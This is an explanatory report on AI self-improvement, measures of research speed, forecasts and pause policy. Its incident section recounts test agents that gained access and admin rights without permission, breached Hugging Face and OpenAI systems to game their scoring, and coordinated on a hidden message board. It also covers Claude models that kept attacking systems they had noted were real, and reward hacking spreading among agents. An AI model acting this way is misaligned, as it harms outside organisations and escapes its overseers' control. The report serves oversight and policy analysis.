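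Staff surveys give higher numbers. In March 2026 the typical respondent at Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain. On a straightforward reading, this means the company would be equally happy to give up AI if its technical staff could do four hours' work in every hour, including in meetings and while thinking. Redwood Research considered that very unlikely in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. By October, staff voting with emoji in informal Slack polls reported an average gain of about 12-fold from the best internal model. METR treated this as very loose evidence. People are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In METR's 2025 trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about 20%.

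Cotra nevertheless thinks the October figure could be roughly right, and reasons backwards from METR's estimate. Capability grows through better methods and more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall capability to improve twice as fast. Better methods require both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must rise by the square of the speedup in methods, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this figure to about ten because easy ideas now run out sooner.

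This calculation cannot confirm the polls, since it assumes METR's doubling and attributes nearly all of it to AI. Different assumptions also give very different results. Kwa guesses that a gain of about 3.5-fold in researcher output is enough to double the pace of research and development, though he does not estimate the effect on capability. If compute for experiments is a hard limit, even ten times the labour may not be enough to double the pace. In the earlier example where labour and compute replace each other poorly, ten times the labour raised research effort only 1.8-fold. Either that example overstates the limit from compute, or something other than AI contributed more to the doubling at Anthropic than METR supposes.

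### Measures that would settle more

Regulators who follow only general benchmarks can miss the improvements that matter most to AI self-improvement. Anthropic's August risk report described an internal system called Model 2, which the company did not plan to release. On AECI, a general index, Model 2 scored only 1.5 points above Claude Mythos 5, about a month of progress by Mowshowitz's estimate. On CoBench, where models must find the root causes of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic estimates that a model scoring 85% could fully replace its research staff.

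CoBench has its own weaknesses. Anthropic left out the problems that Claude Mythos Preview could reliably diagnose, which lowers that model's score and makes later models look better by comparison. The test also starts with problems that people have already identified as worth solving. It is still closer to a research company's daily work than a composite of public benchmarks is.

METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that its staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR accepted the report's conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research, but only because of evidence that had appeared since. It also noted that Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility of substantial acceleration before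 full automation. Companies could easily improve such surveys with larger samples and finer answer options, but to detect that acceleration they would need to measure the pace of research directly.

Kwa would like companies to measure code quality and how researchers divide their time, which would show whether a large increase in code reflects real progress. If companies regularly published the dates when staff start using each model, outsiders could learn part of what METR could see only from inside.

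None of these figures would show whether safety work is keeping up. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety, but the company dropped the check midway, before METR reached a conclusion. That split is one of the few numbers that could show whether the time AI saves goes into capabilities or oversight.

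## Recorded cases of agents acting before people responded

The response times in the earlier regulator example were illustrative. Since July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of AI agents breaking into other organisations' computer systems during tests, with dates that show how long some stages of the response took. Staff took anywhere from days to months to realise they needed to stop the agents, and began stopping them within hours of deciding to.

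### Missed signs at OpenAI

OpenAI's technical report traces its case to training runs in May. On 12 May an agent could not get a file it needed, so it left a note for other agents on a shared internal server. Others found the note and added their own, and the server became a message board. By 26 May agents had reached the internet without permission, partly by using information on the board. Around the same time, an OpenAI team saw some of this activity.

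Another 40 days passed before anyone shut the server down. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, and saw that agents were using the server as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. Agents had gained administrator rights over the server the day before the alert. Responders discovered this only on 5 July, after the agents' traffic had crashed the server, and they took it offline that day.

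According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or what the communication between agents meant. But one team had seen the board in use in May, and responders had seen it in June. The delay came from assessing this information and passing it on, since the company already had what it needed.

Testing resumed on 7 July with a rebuilt server and several fixes. Agents reached the internet again less than 47 hours after the new server came online, and they started a new message board later that day. These agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained while the old board was in use. OpenAI later found that serious unauthorised communication between agents had risen sharply during one of the model's training runs. Responders had erased the old messages, but the model probably still had a tendency to communicate without authorisation.

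### The breach of Hugging Face

The agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who work at METR and Redwood Research, established from OpenAI's records that about 1,200 agents used the new board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Many of the agents had test tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way. They looked for other ways to get a passing score, and attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about the scoring.

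Three hours after the first message on the board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's production systems at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, when about a fifth of the active agents were involved. Hundreds more joined the attack around noon, and in the end over 90% of the 533 agents active in that period took part. The agents went from running commands on a single Hugging Face machine to administrator-level control of several clusters in under 13 hours.

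Hugging Face's security tools produced signals during the attack, but nobody connected them in time, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Staff cut off access on Monday 13 July. The last recorded action came at 14:14, about 58 hours after the first breach. About 94% of the roughly 17,600 recovered actions took place before that Monday, and the weekend may have contributed to the delay. Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that a serious alert would now reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

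The attack had already slowed by then because a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment around 01:30 on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended the agents' runs. The stop had little to do with Hugging Face's response, and OpenAI did not yet know about the attack. If those agents had kept running, the same delay could have allowed much more damage.

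Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer and asked whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. At 12:03 on 19 July an alert flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems, and at 17:37 responders began stopping the test runs. In the five and a half hours between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the agents also gained administrator-level access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure. One agent completed its assigned challenge at 17:34, three minutes before the responders acted.

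OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials it had found during its investigation. Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attacker had used them, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). OpenAI went public the next day and described the events of May and June at a security conference on 5 August.

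OpenAI took longer to stop the model than to stop the test. By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload using that family of research models was shut down. On 29 July, ten days after the alert, OpenAI found and shut down one more version. A company that promises to pause work on a model would need a complete list of where the model is running, and OpenAI did not have one even during an emergency.

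OpenAI has since extended its automatic monitoring of what models write while they reason. It estimates that the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI had already studied that case, so the estimate is weaker evidence of how the system would handle an unfamiliar one. OpenAI now also expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm, and this change may matter more than the monitoring. In June, the on-call staff let the test continue without having found the takeover of the server. Under the new rule, staff must justify continuing, as in the stricter version of the pause trigger described earlier.

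### How long it took to understand the attack

Hugging Face used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. This took hours instead of the usual days. It had first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so Hugging Face switched to a model it could run on its own machines.

The outside investigation took longer. Its three members spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August (METR, 2026). They had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and used roughly $400,000 worth of AI analysis to review them. They published their findings on 26 August, 46 days after the breach.

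GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, did most of that analysis. It made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents whose transcripts it was reading. The investigators noticed no deliberate deception, but were not confident they would have detected it. Using AI made the assessment much faster, but left them less sure of the result than they would have been if there had been few enough transcripts to read themselves.

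### Anthropic's undetected incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the partner that ran the test environment had left a connection open.

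The earliest of these runs date from April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all cybersecurity tests that day and had identified all three incidents by 24 July. It notified the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The earliest break-ins had gone unnoticed for 12 to 16 weeks, and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything either.

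In all four runs that affected one organisation, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote in its reasoning that the system it was attacking was real, then continued the attack. Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Someone reading transcripts at random would have been unlikely to find it, since only about one run in 23,500 was affected.

Two of the incidents ended without any human decision. In one, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, and the registry's automated security removed it after about an hour. By then the package had run on 15 real systems. In the other, an internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped the attack. Anthropic cautions that three isolated incidents cannot show whether newer models behave better.

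According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, the review also missed a January case in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's system, because the first search left out the batch containing the transcripts. The break-in went undetected for at least 24 weeks, even though Anthropic was looking for this kind of event by the end of that time.

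### Cheating that spreads through a group

Google DeepMind ran a simulated mathematics conference with a hundred AI agents. A way to get credit for empty proofs spread among them, and the contest collapsed in about half an hour. Some agents complained, but people read the complaints only after the collapse, so detection was again the slowest stage.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran controlled experiments with 20,111 agents to study how cheating spreads between agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that it could pass only by cheating, which its instructions forbade. Among agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% cheated when working alone and 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

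Catching cheats did not reliably stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that saw one in the shared record went on to cheat. Warnings from honest agents worked better. In networks of 256 agents, the share that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds without warnings, but reached only 12% with them. Warnings can therefore slow the spread if other agents read them, even if no person does.

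Cheating also did not always spread. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, earlier exposure to cheating made little difference: the cheating rate was 39% with exposure and 32% without it. This suggests that replacing the agents can contain an outbreak. Replacing them did not work at OpenAI, but Vaid's experiments don't cover that situation, because their models stayed fixed, while OpenAI had trained its research model during the earlier episode.

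### Which stage was slowest

The table puts the dated cases side by side. The Hugging Face breach appears twice because the two companies learned of it separately.

| Case (2026) | Start | First sign | People notice | Stop | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First message board at OpenAI | 12 May | about 26 May | about 26 May | 5 July | 5 August |
| Breach, from Hugging Face's side | 11 July | during the attack | by 13 July | 13 July | 16 July |
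| Breach, from OpenAI's side | 8 July | 19 July | 19 July | 19 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | from April | in the first transcripts | 23 July | 23 July | 30 July |

In the case of the first message board, the longest delay came after people had noticed the activity, while they judged whether it was serious. Most of Hugging Face's 58 hours passed before anyone connected the signals. OpenAI took more than 11 days to detect the second episode, and Anthropic took months to detect its first. A faster way to switch off the agents would not have saved much time in any of these cases.

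When companies oversaw their own agents, detection took most of the time, whereas in the regulator example it took only two of the 16 weeks. This supports the earlier point that a company can stop its own agents quickly, but it doesn't support the assumption that the company will know when to stop them. If capability doubles every four months, it grows by about 7% in the time OpenAI took to notice the second episode, and by 60% to 90% in the time Anthropic's earliest incidents went unnoticed.

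The cases also complicate the argument for setting limits early so that they work even when nobody is watching. An early limit saves response time only if someone keeps checking that it holds. Both companies meant to keep these tests off the open internet, but OpenAI's agents got past its limit, and Anthropic's was missing without anyone realising.

### How typical these delays are

These agents were working on set tasks, not improving themselves, so the cases show how quickly a group of agents can act but not how an accelerating self-improvement loop would behave. The break-ins also happened during cybersecurity tests, for which the companies had switched off safeguards they use in their products. Both companies believe those safeguards would have caught or blocked most of the dangerous behaviour. If so, the delays are better evidence about internal research, where a self-improvement loop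 would run, than about products in public use.

A handful of cases cannot establish a typical delay. The published delays may be too long because companies that stop an agent within minutes may never report it, or too short because they exclude incidents that nobody has noticed yet. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically.

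Much of the timing is also known only from the companies' own accounts. OpenAI had no legal duty to publish this much detail, as Platformer points out. Wijk and colleagues could confirm much of what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, but not how OpenAI handled the earlier warnings, because their agreement with the company excluded its detection and response from the investigation. Outsiders could check those stages too, including in the cases that ended quickly, if they had a log of when each incident began, when the first alert came, who assessed it and when the agents stopped.

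## What researchers and forecasters expect

No one can tell from records of past incidents how fast AI research will go once AI does most of it, so governments and companies have to rely partly on the judgement of people who build or study AI. Many of these people worry that AI will develop faster than people can oversee it, but they disagree about how far AI self-improvement will go and what to do about it.

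### Interviews with 25 researchers

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at frontier companies, four used to, nine were at universities, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. They found seven of the participants through papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through conference workshops, and ten through professional contacts and recommendations. They also asked people to suggest others who might disagree with them.

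Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen raised the concern that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI systems could improve themselves recursively, but 16 doubted on technical grounds that growth would be explosive. At least 11 people must therefore have ranked the risk among the worst while doubting explosive growth. These views are consistent because AI could develop too fast for people to oversee even if growth were not explosive.

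Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvements, while university researchers more often saw obstacles that would require new ideas. Company staff said their leaders encouraged them to discuss self-improvement, but a PhD student said that anyone who raised it at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Company staff may know more, since they see new models first. But some people join these companies because they already believe in rapid progress, and sceptics in the study pointed out that companies with investors to please have reason to exaggerate.

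The researchers were divided over "red lines", limits that would trigger a major response from developers or governments. A precise threshold is easier to check, but may have little to do with the danger. One researcher expected verification to be "a nightmare". Another, who had left a frontier company, said early limits could hold back useful work but "setting them too late means they're useless when you actually need them". A third predicted that developers might reach any near-term threshold and find that it didn't matter much, as may have happened with Anthropic's early-warning threshold in 2026.

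Many who doubted red lines preferred transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far companies have automated their research. These reports could help outsiders detect a problem, but they don't shorten the time needed to choose and enforce a measure.

Reports would matter more if companies kept their best research systems to themselves. Of the 20 people who gave a clear view, half expected companies to do so and a fifth expected public release. The paper's abstract gives a different count, in which 17 of 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve such systems for internal use. These counts depend on how the open-ended interview answers were sorted. One author devised the categories alone, and Claude sorted the answers used in the charts.

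### Four pictures of automation

In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop for company researchers, officials, academics and forecasters. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, describe four ways in which automation might proceed:

- Explosion: AI takes over more and more of the research, and each gain speeds up the next. The boost to productivity grows from perhaps 20% to tenfold, a hundredfold and beyond, until people play almost no part.
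- Fizzle: AI takes over more and more of the research, but the results are too meagre to keep progress compounding, and capabilities level off fairly early.
- Amdahl's law: AI speeds up coding and experiments but cannot take over other tasks, such as devising new research programmes. Those tasks keep the overall pace manageable.
- Expanding pie: progress keeps creating new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do. It may be very fast, but people remain central to it.

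In the expanding pie scenario, people would still do essential research, but they might have no more time to check the AI's work than they would in an intelligence explosion.

Participants found it hard to settle which view was right, because each side could explain away the other's evidence. A sceptic who expects slow progress might point out that AI models struggle to use a mouse and keyboard. An optimist about AI's abilities can reply that the models only lack good software tools and will catch up once they get them. If the optimist then points to the growing share of research tasks that AI can do, the sceptic can answer that these are the easiest tasks to specify and check, so rapid progress on them only means reaching the next obstacle sooner.

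The same disagreement continued a year later. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development, where "leading" meant that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. In Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, took Anthropic's data as a sign that research was nearing full autonomy. He called this "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said that developers had for years used AI models to help build their successors. He thought attempts to have AI train better AI had brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps.

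Better measurements might not settle the matter early enough. Toner and colleagues rank research tasks by level, from engineering through experiments and new ideas to strategy. When they wrote, they knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels. AI might show little progress at those levels until shortly before it could do all the tasks, so they suggest measuring how quickly it advances through the lower levels.

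Participants also disagreed about whether AI that excels at AI research would quickly excel at other things. If it needed a lot of new data or slow physical experiments in each field, large effects outside a company would come some time after full automation of AI research inside it. Governments could use that time to act, but only if they knew about the automation. The workshop's report warns that an enormous acceleration could happen in secret.

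Despite these differences, workshop participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and that people should start preparing now. Their agreement is stronger evidence than it would be from a like-minded group, because some of them expected rapid progress and others expected a plateau. But they did not settle on strong policy recommendations.

### Forecasts with dates

In October 2025, OpenAI announced a goal to build a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Jack Clark of Anthropic has estimated a 60% chance that an AI system will build its own successor without people by the end of 2028. Salvaggio quotes the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel as predicting in November 2026 that AI would be as good as the best human AI researchers within "a couple of months", and at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030 or earlier.

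These forecasts concern different events. A company could have AI that matches its best researchers and still keep people in charge of building the next model. Patel would then be right, but Clark's event would not have happened. OpenAI's date is a target rather than a probability, and a company can set an ambitious target to attract staff and investors. Patel's forecast will be the first that can be checked, in early 2027.

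Two forecasts from the 2025 interviews can already be partly checked. A researcher at a frontier company assumed that METR's time horizons would double every four months and thought it might take five more doublings to reach 40-hour tasks, which pointed to spring 2027. The newest horizon, about one working week, arrived in November 2026, roughly five months early, although METR had changed its test by then. A PhD student at Stanford expected AI to find ways to make pre-training significantly more efficient within one or two years, so by autumn 2027 at the latest. After one year, METR had found only early signs of this at Anthropic. So far, progress has been faster than expected on the test with a clear score and harder to judge on open-ended research, but two forecasts are too few to establish a pattern.

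Readers can also check whether a forecaster's preferred policy fits the forecast. Dario Amodei had wanted to start with transparency laws, even though he put "powerful AI" only one or two years away. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* called this gradual approach "dangerously naive" on his own timeline, because governments move slowly. The criticism holds whether or not his forecast was right, since anyone who expects a danger within two years needs measures that can take effect by then.

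### The sceptics

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly. They doubt that capabilities alone will determine how quickly society changes, because people and organisations take time to adapt. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They want to reform such institutions instead of treating the delays as permanent, and they consider society's resilience to AI's harms the most neglected defence. Two of them compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute.

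If they are right, overseers have more time to deal with harms that depend on widespread use, such as job losses, but no extra time for harms that begin inside an AI company. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in an internal test, so no business or government agency had to adopt them first.

Kapoor and colleagues take recursive self-improvement seriously and want regular tests for it. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. Part of their evidence is an experiment from summer 2026, which Salvaggio also cites. AI agents received research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Without seeing the papers, the agents had to design, run and evaluate the studies themselves. Human experts graded the results and firmly rejected them. The agents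 made poor use of feedback and kept using approaches that had plainly failed.

This result is direct evidence that AI could not yet replace researchers in mid-2026. It does not show how long that will remain true, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat such tests with newer models. Both sceptical articles rely on the same experiment, so their agreement on this point shouldn't count as two independent findings.

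Salvaggio also questions what the "self" in self-improvement refers to. Every self-improvement loop replaces human judgement with an automatic signal of success, and it can only be as good as that signal. He adds that many copies of one model lack the variety that a loop needs, so if left alone they may keep returning to similar ideas. Weco AI's experiment fits part of this argument, since its agent kept improving with varied tasks and hidden scoring data that people had supplied. Salvaggio's objection is therefore strongest against a loop with no people in it, because people who choose the problems can provide both the variety and the signal.

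The Internet Governance Project (IGP), a digital policy research group, rejects the idea more broadly. In June 2026, it responded to Anthropic's renewed interest in a pause by noting that earlier warnings had not come true. Three years after an open letter called for a pause, humanity still existed and US unemployment was 4.3%. This counts against predictions of quick catastrophe or mass unemployment, but it is weak evidence about the speed of AI research, which can double without affecting the job market.

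IGP also disputes that self-improving software would lead to an all-powerful, autonomous system, but the case for early limits does not depend on such a system. IGP's objection to a global pause is harder to answer. Each country would have a strong incentive to break the pause, and other countries could not force a large and powerful state to comply, even if they caught it. Someone could accept the case for early limits and still agree with this objection.

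### What the public wants

In April 2023, YouGov (2023) found broad support for a pause in the United States. It told 20,810 adults about the open letter, which more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed, and quoted its warning of "profound risks to society and humanity". It then asked about "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development", which about 69% supported and 13% opposed.

Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports a summer 2025 poll about a different pause. The pollster told 1,509 adults that some experts had proposed temporarily pausing development of AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, "until stronger regulations are in place". Of those polled, 67% were in favour, 16% were opposed and 17% were not sure.

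The proposals differ greatly despite the similar results, because a pause that lasts until governments pass regulations could go on for years. Both questions also mentioned supporters of a pause but no opponents. Support might fall if respondents heard President Trump's reason for opposing a slowdown, which is that China would gain an advantage.

In February 2026, 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In late September, after the break-ins and a series of public warnings, an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults found that 64% thought so, as Labow (2026) reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. The share was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. The two polls offered slightly different answers, but they give little sign that the summer's events changed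 many minds about the pace.

People who think AI is moving too fast do not necessarily want a pause. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, and almost as many wanted it to prioritise protecting workers. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) adds that slightly under half considered competition with China highly important. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also from September, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Views also depend on the kind of AI being built. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that more than half of US voters in an October survey opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

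Governments can use polls like these to gauge how much political support a slowdown might have. The polls are poor evidence about whether the self-improvement loop is accelerating or whether a pause would work, because most respondents have no special knowledge of either.

### Who answers, and what they stand to gain

Experts know more, but those who agree to be interviewed may not be typical. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25, of whom 20 (80%) ranked automated AI research among the most severe risks. The share of everyone invited who holds that view could be anywhere from 11%, if none of the 157 who did not take part share it, to 97%, if all of them do. The 80% figure is therefore very weak evidence of how common the view is. Field and colleagues don't claim a consensus, and their interviews are more useful for the reasons people gave.

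Both sides have interests at stake. METR published its findings about two weeks before Anthropic's planned share sale. Salvaggio reports that the company sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion in the sale. Evidence of rapid progress could make the shares more attractive, but evidence of danger might bring regulation. On the sceptical side, Kapoor and colleagues set out their position while launching a research organisation built around it, and one professor in the interviews said academic culture rewards criticism.

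Employees of AI companies have some of the strongest financial interests in AI, but they also see models months before anyone else. A regulator could make better use of what they know by running an anonymous survey of staff at several companies every few months, with the same questions about what will happen by specific dates. Comparing the answers with later events would show whose forecasts deserve weight, and a sudden change in the answers might give outsiders an early warning.

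## What a pause stops, and how its effect depends on timing

The polls that found about two thirds of Americans in favour of a pause did not specify what would stop. A halt to large training runs, a freeze on chips and a ban on using AI for research would each interrupt the self-improvement loop at a different point and leave the rest of it running. The benefit also depends on when the pause starts, who joins it and what people do with the time.

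### What keeps running

If companies stop only large training runs, they produce no new base models, but most of the self-improvement loop continues. Staff and AI agents can still look for better methods in small experiments, rewrite the code around an existing model and improve the model itself through post-training. Chan and colleagues describe repeated post-training as a possible way around slow training runs, and it would also be a way around a ban on large runs.

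Under a freeze on compute growth, companies can still train any model they want on the chips they already own, and their methods keep improving. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), estimates of how fast the compute requirement for a given capability falls range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Even at the lowest rate, after two years a company could do with its existing chips what would have taken nine times as many at the start. A legal ceiling on training compute would have to fall at the same rate to stay effective. Eventually, dangerous models might fit on clusters too small for anyone to monitor.

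Researchers disagree about how much methods would keep improving on fixed hardware. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogued past innovations and found that capping compute at either the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, or eight H100 chips would have blocked only about half of them. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) found that methods that help at any scale, when combined in very small language models, were worth up to 3.5 times as much compute. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that new methods have helped large developers far more than small ones, and concluded that limits on compute may substantially slow algorithmic progress. These findings are compatible. A team with one server might find half of all innovations and still miss most of the gain at the frontier, because a count of innovations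 gives a minor trick the same weight as the transformer.

A halt to algorithmic research would leave companies free to train larger models with the methods they have. If compute doubles every six months, the largest possible training run quadruples each year. This kind of halt is also the hardest to define, since a better method may consist of a few lines of code. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* nevertheless argues that oversight has to extend to algorithmic research, because hardware restrictions cannot prevent all the gains from better algorithms.

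Barring companies from using AI to build AI would break the self-improvement loop, but people could still do the work themselves. By METR's rough figures, Anthropic's progress would continue at about 60% of its current rate without AI. A ban today would therefore slow progress rather than stop it, though its effect would grow as AI took over more of the work. It would also deprive safety researchers of AI's help unless it exempted them.

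### What six months are worth

If a pause stops a measure of capability from growing at all for six months, the number of doublings it defers is six months divided by the doubling time. If the pause starts late, the number of doublings that happen before it starts is the delay divided by the doubling time.

| Doubling time | A six-month pause defers | A four-month delay lets through |
|---|---|---|
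| 6 months | 1 doubling (2-fold growth) | two thirds of a doubling (1.6-fold) |
| 1 month | 6 doublings (64-fold) | 4 doublings (16-fold) |

The loop therefore makes a pause more valuable and delay more harmful. The pause gives people the same six months in both rows, but more growth happens without it in the fast case. If a safety team needs six months to learn how to monitor today's best model, then without the pause the measure would have doubled by the time the team finished in the slow case, and grown 64-fold in the fast one.

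A four-month delay is realistic, because METR's verdict on Anthropic's early-warning threshold appeared about four months after the date of the models it covered. If a six-month pause has a fixed end date, that delay shortens it to two months, and it defers two doublings in the fast case instead of six.

### The overhang

If large training runs halt for two years while algorithmic progress doubles efficiency every eight months, efficiency doubles three times. When the halt ends, a training run of the old size achieves what would have taken eight times the compute before. Under the relation in Cunningham and colleagues, each doubling adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, so three add about 13.5. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8 are 16 points apart, with several models released between them. After the halt, a single model could bring nearly as large a gain.

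If companies keep buying chips during the two-year halt and compute doubles every six months, they end with 16 times the compute. Together with better methods, this allows a 128-fold jump. Without the halt, capability would have risen at least as far over the same period, but in smaller steps. Ord explains that larger jumps between releases take away society's chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do.

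The eightfold figure assumes that research continues at full speed without large runs. If the most valuable methods pay off only at scale, researchers would find fewer of them during a halt. If the halt cut the rate of algorithmic progress in half, efficiency would go through one and a half doublings in two years, and the overhang would be 2.8-fold. But nobody would have tested the new methods at full scale, so the results of the first large run afterwards would be harder to predict.

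How a pause ends matters as much as what builds up during it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows that a company that resumes after a year's pause with four times the compute can follow its original schedule exactly if it gives capability research an eighth of its compute instead of half. A lower cap on training runs can similarly offset better methods, since after an eightfold gain in efficiency, a run one eighth the size produces a similar model. Regulators could then raise the cap step by step.

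Whoever sets the cap would need to know how much methods had improved, and published estimates of the rate of improvement differ 20-fold. They would also have to keep limits in force when every company had the most to gain from lifting them. The overhang is a good argument against a pause that ends all at once, but a weaker one against a pause that ends gradually, provided the exit rules hold.

### Early, late or on a trigger

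Gan, an economist, examines timing with a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the scenario, AI takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at almost everything, and there is a 75% chance that people permanently lose control along the way. The 75% is one group's judgement, and Gan cites much lower estimates, including medians of 5 to 10% in surveys of AI researchers. For deciding when to pause, the total risk matters less than how it builds up, and in this scenario most of it comes near the end.

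The best argument for pausing early is that waiting adds little risk while models are weak, and whatever people learn in that time makes every later model safer. In Gan's model, a 12-month pause at the start adds almost nothing to the risk, while a year of ordinary safety research cuts the danger of each later stage by 64%, so the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 40%. The 40% illustrates the argument but isn't evidence for it, because it is another of the AI Futures Project's judgements, and Gan chose the productivity of safety research so that the model would reproduce it.

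In the main reply, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that slowing AI made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any great extent, and he compares aligning them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Gan's 40%, however, depends on the assumption that a month of safety research achieves as much with weak models as with strong ones, and that its lessons carry over to the strong ones.

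Amodei's argument supports slowing down now. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well, and he believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Bostrom would wait longer and pause briefly before full deployment, when AI could do much of the safety work itself.

Gan's scenario shows why a late pause is both appealing and risky. By his equations, only about 7% of the total danger has accumulated by month 10, so a pause then would still precede nearly all of it. The share reaches 11% at month 12, a third at month 16 and about half at month 17, and the rest accumulates in the final month. If people plan a pause for month 12 but start it four months late, three times as much danger will have accumulated as they intended. If they plan one for month 16 but start it two months late, all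 of the danger will have accumulated before the pause begins.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers a further problem for late measures, which arises when a second country keeps racing. In that case, rules that slow the leader mainly near the end of the race lower its own risk but raise the risk to the world, because the rival can catch up when both have very capable systems.

In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities and pausing when a model fails. They point out that such capabilities can emerge unpredictably, which is a good reason to base a pause on test results instead of guessing a date in advance. Development continues as long as models pass, so companies do not have to halt before there is evidence of danger.

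But a test can miss a capability that nobody expected, and confirming a result takes time. If confirmation takes four months, the trigger for a pause must be set four months of growth below the dangerous level. That margin is 1.6-fold if capability doubles every six months, but 16-fold if it doubles every month, and the trigger would then stop work on models that most people consider harmless. As the self-improvement loop speeds up, a safe trigger therefore becomes an early pause and has the same drawbacks.

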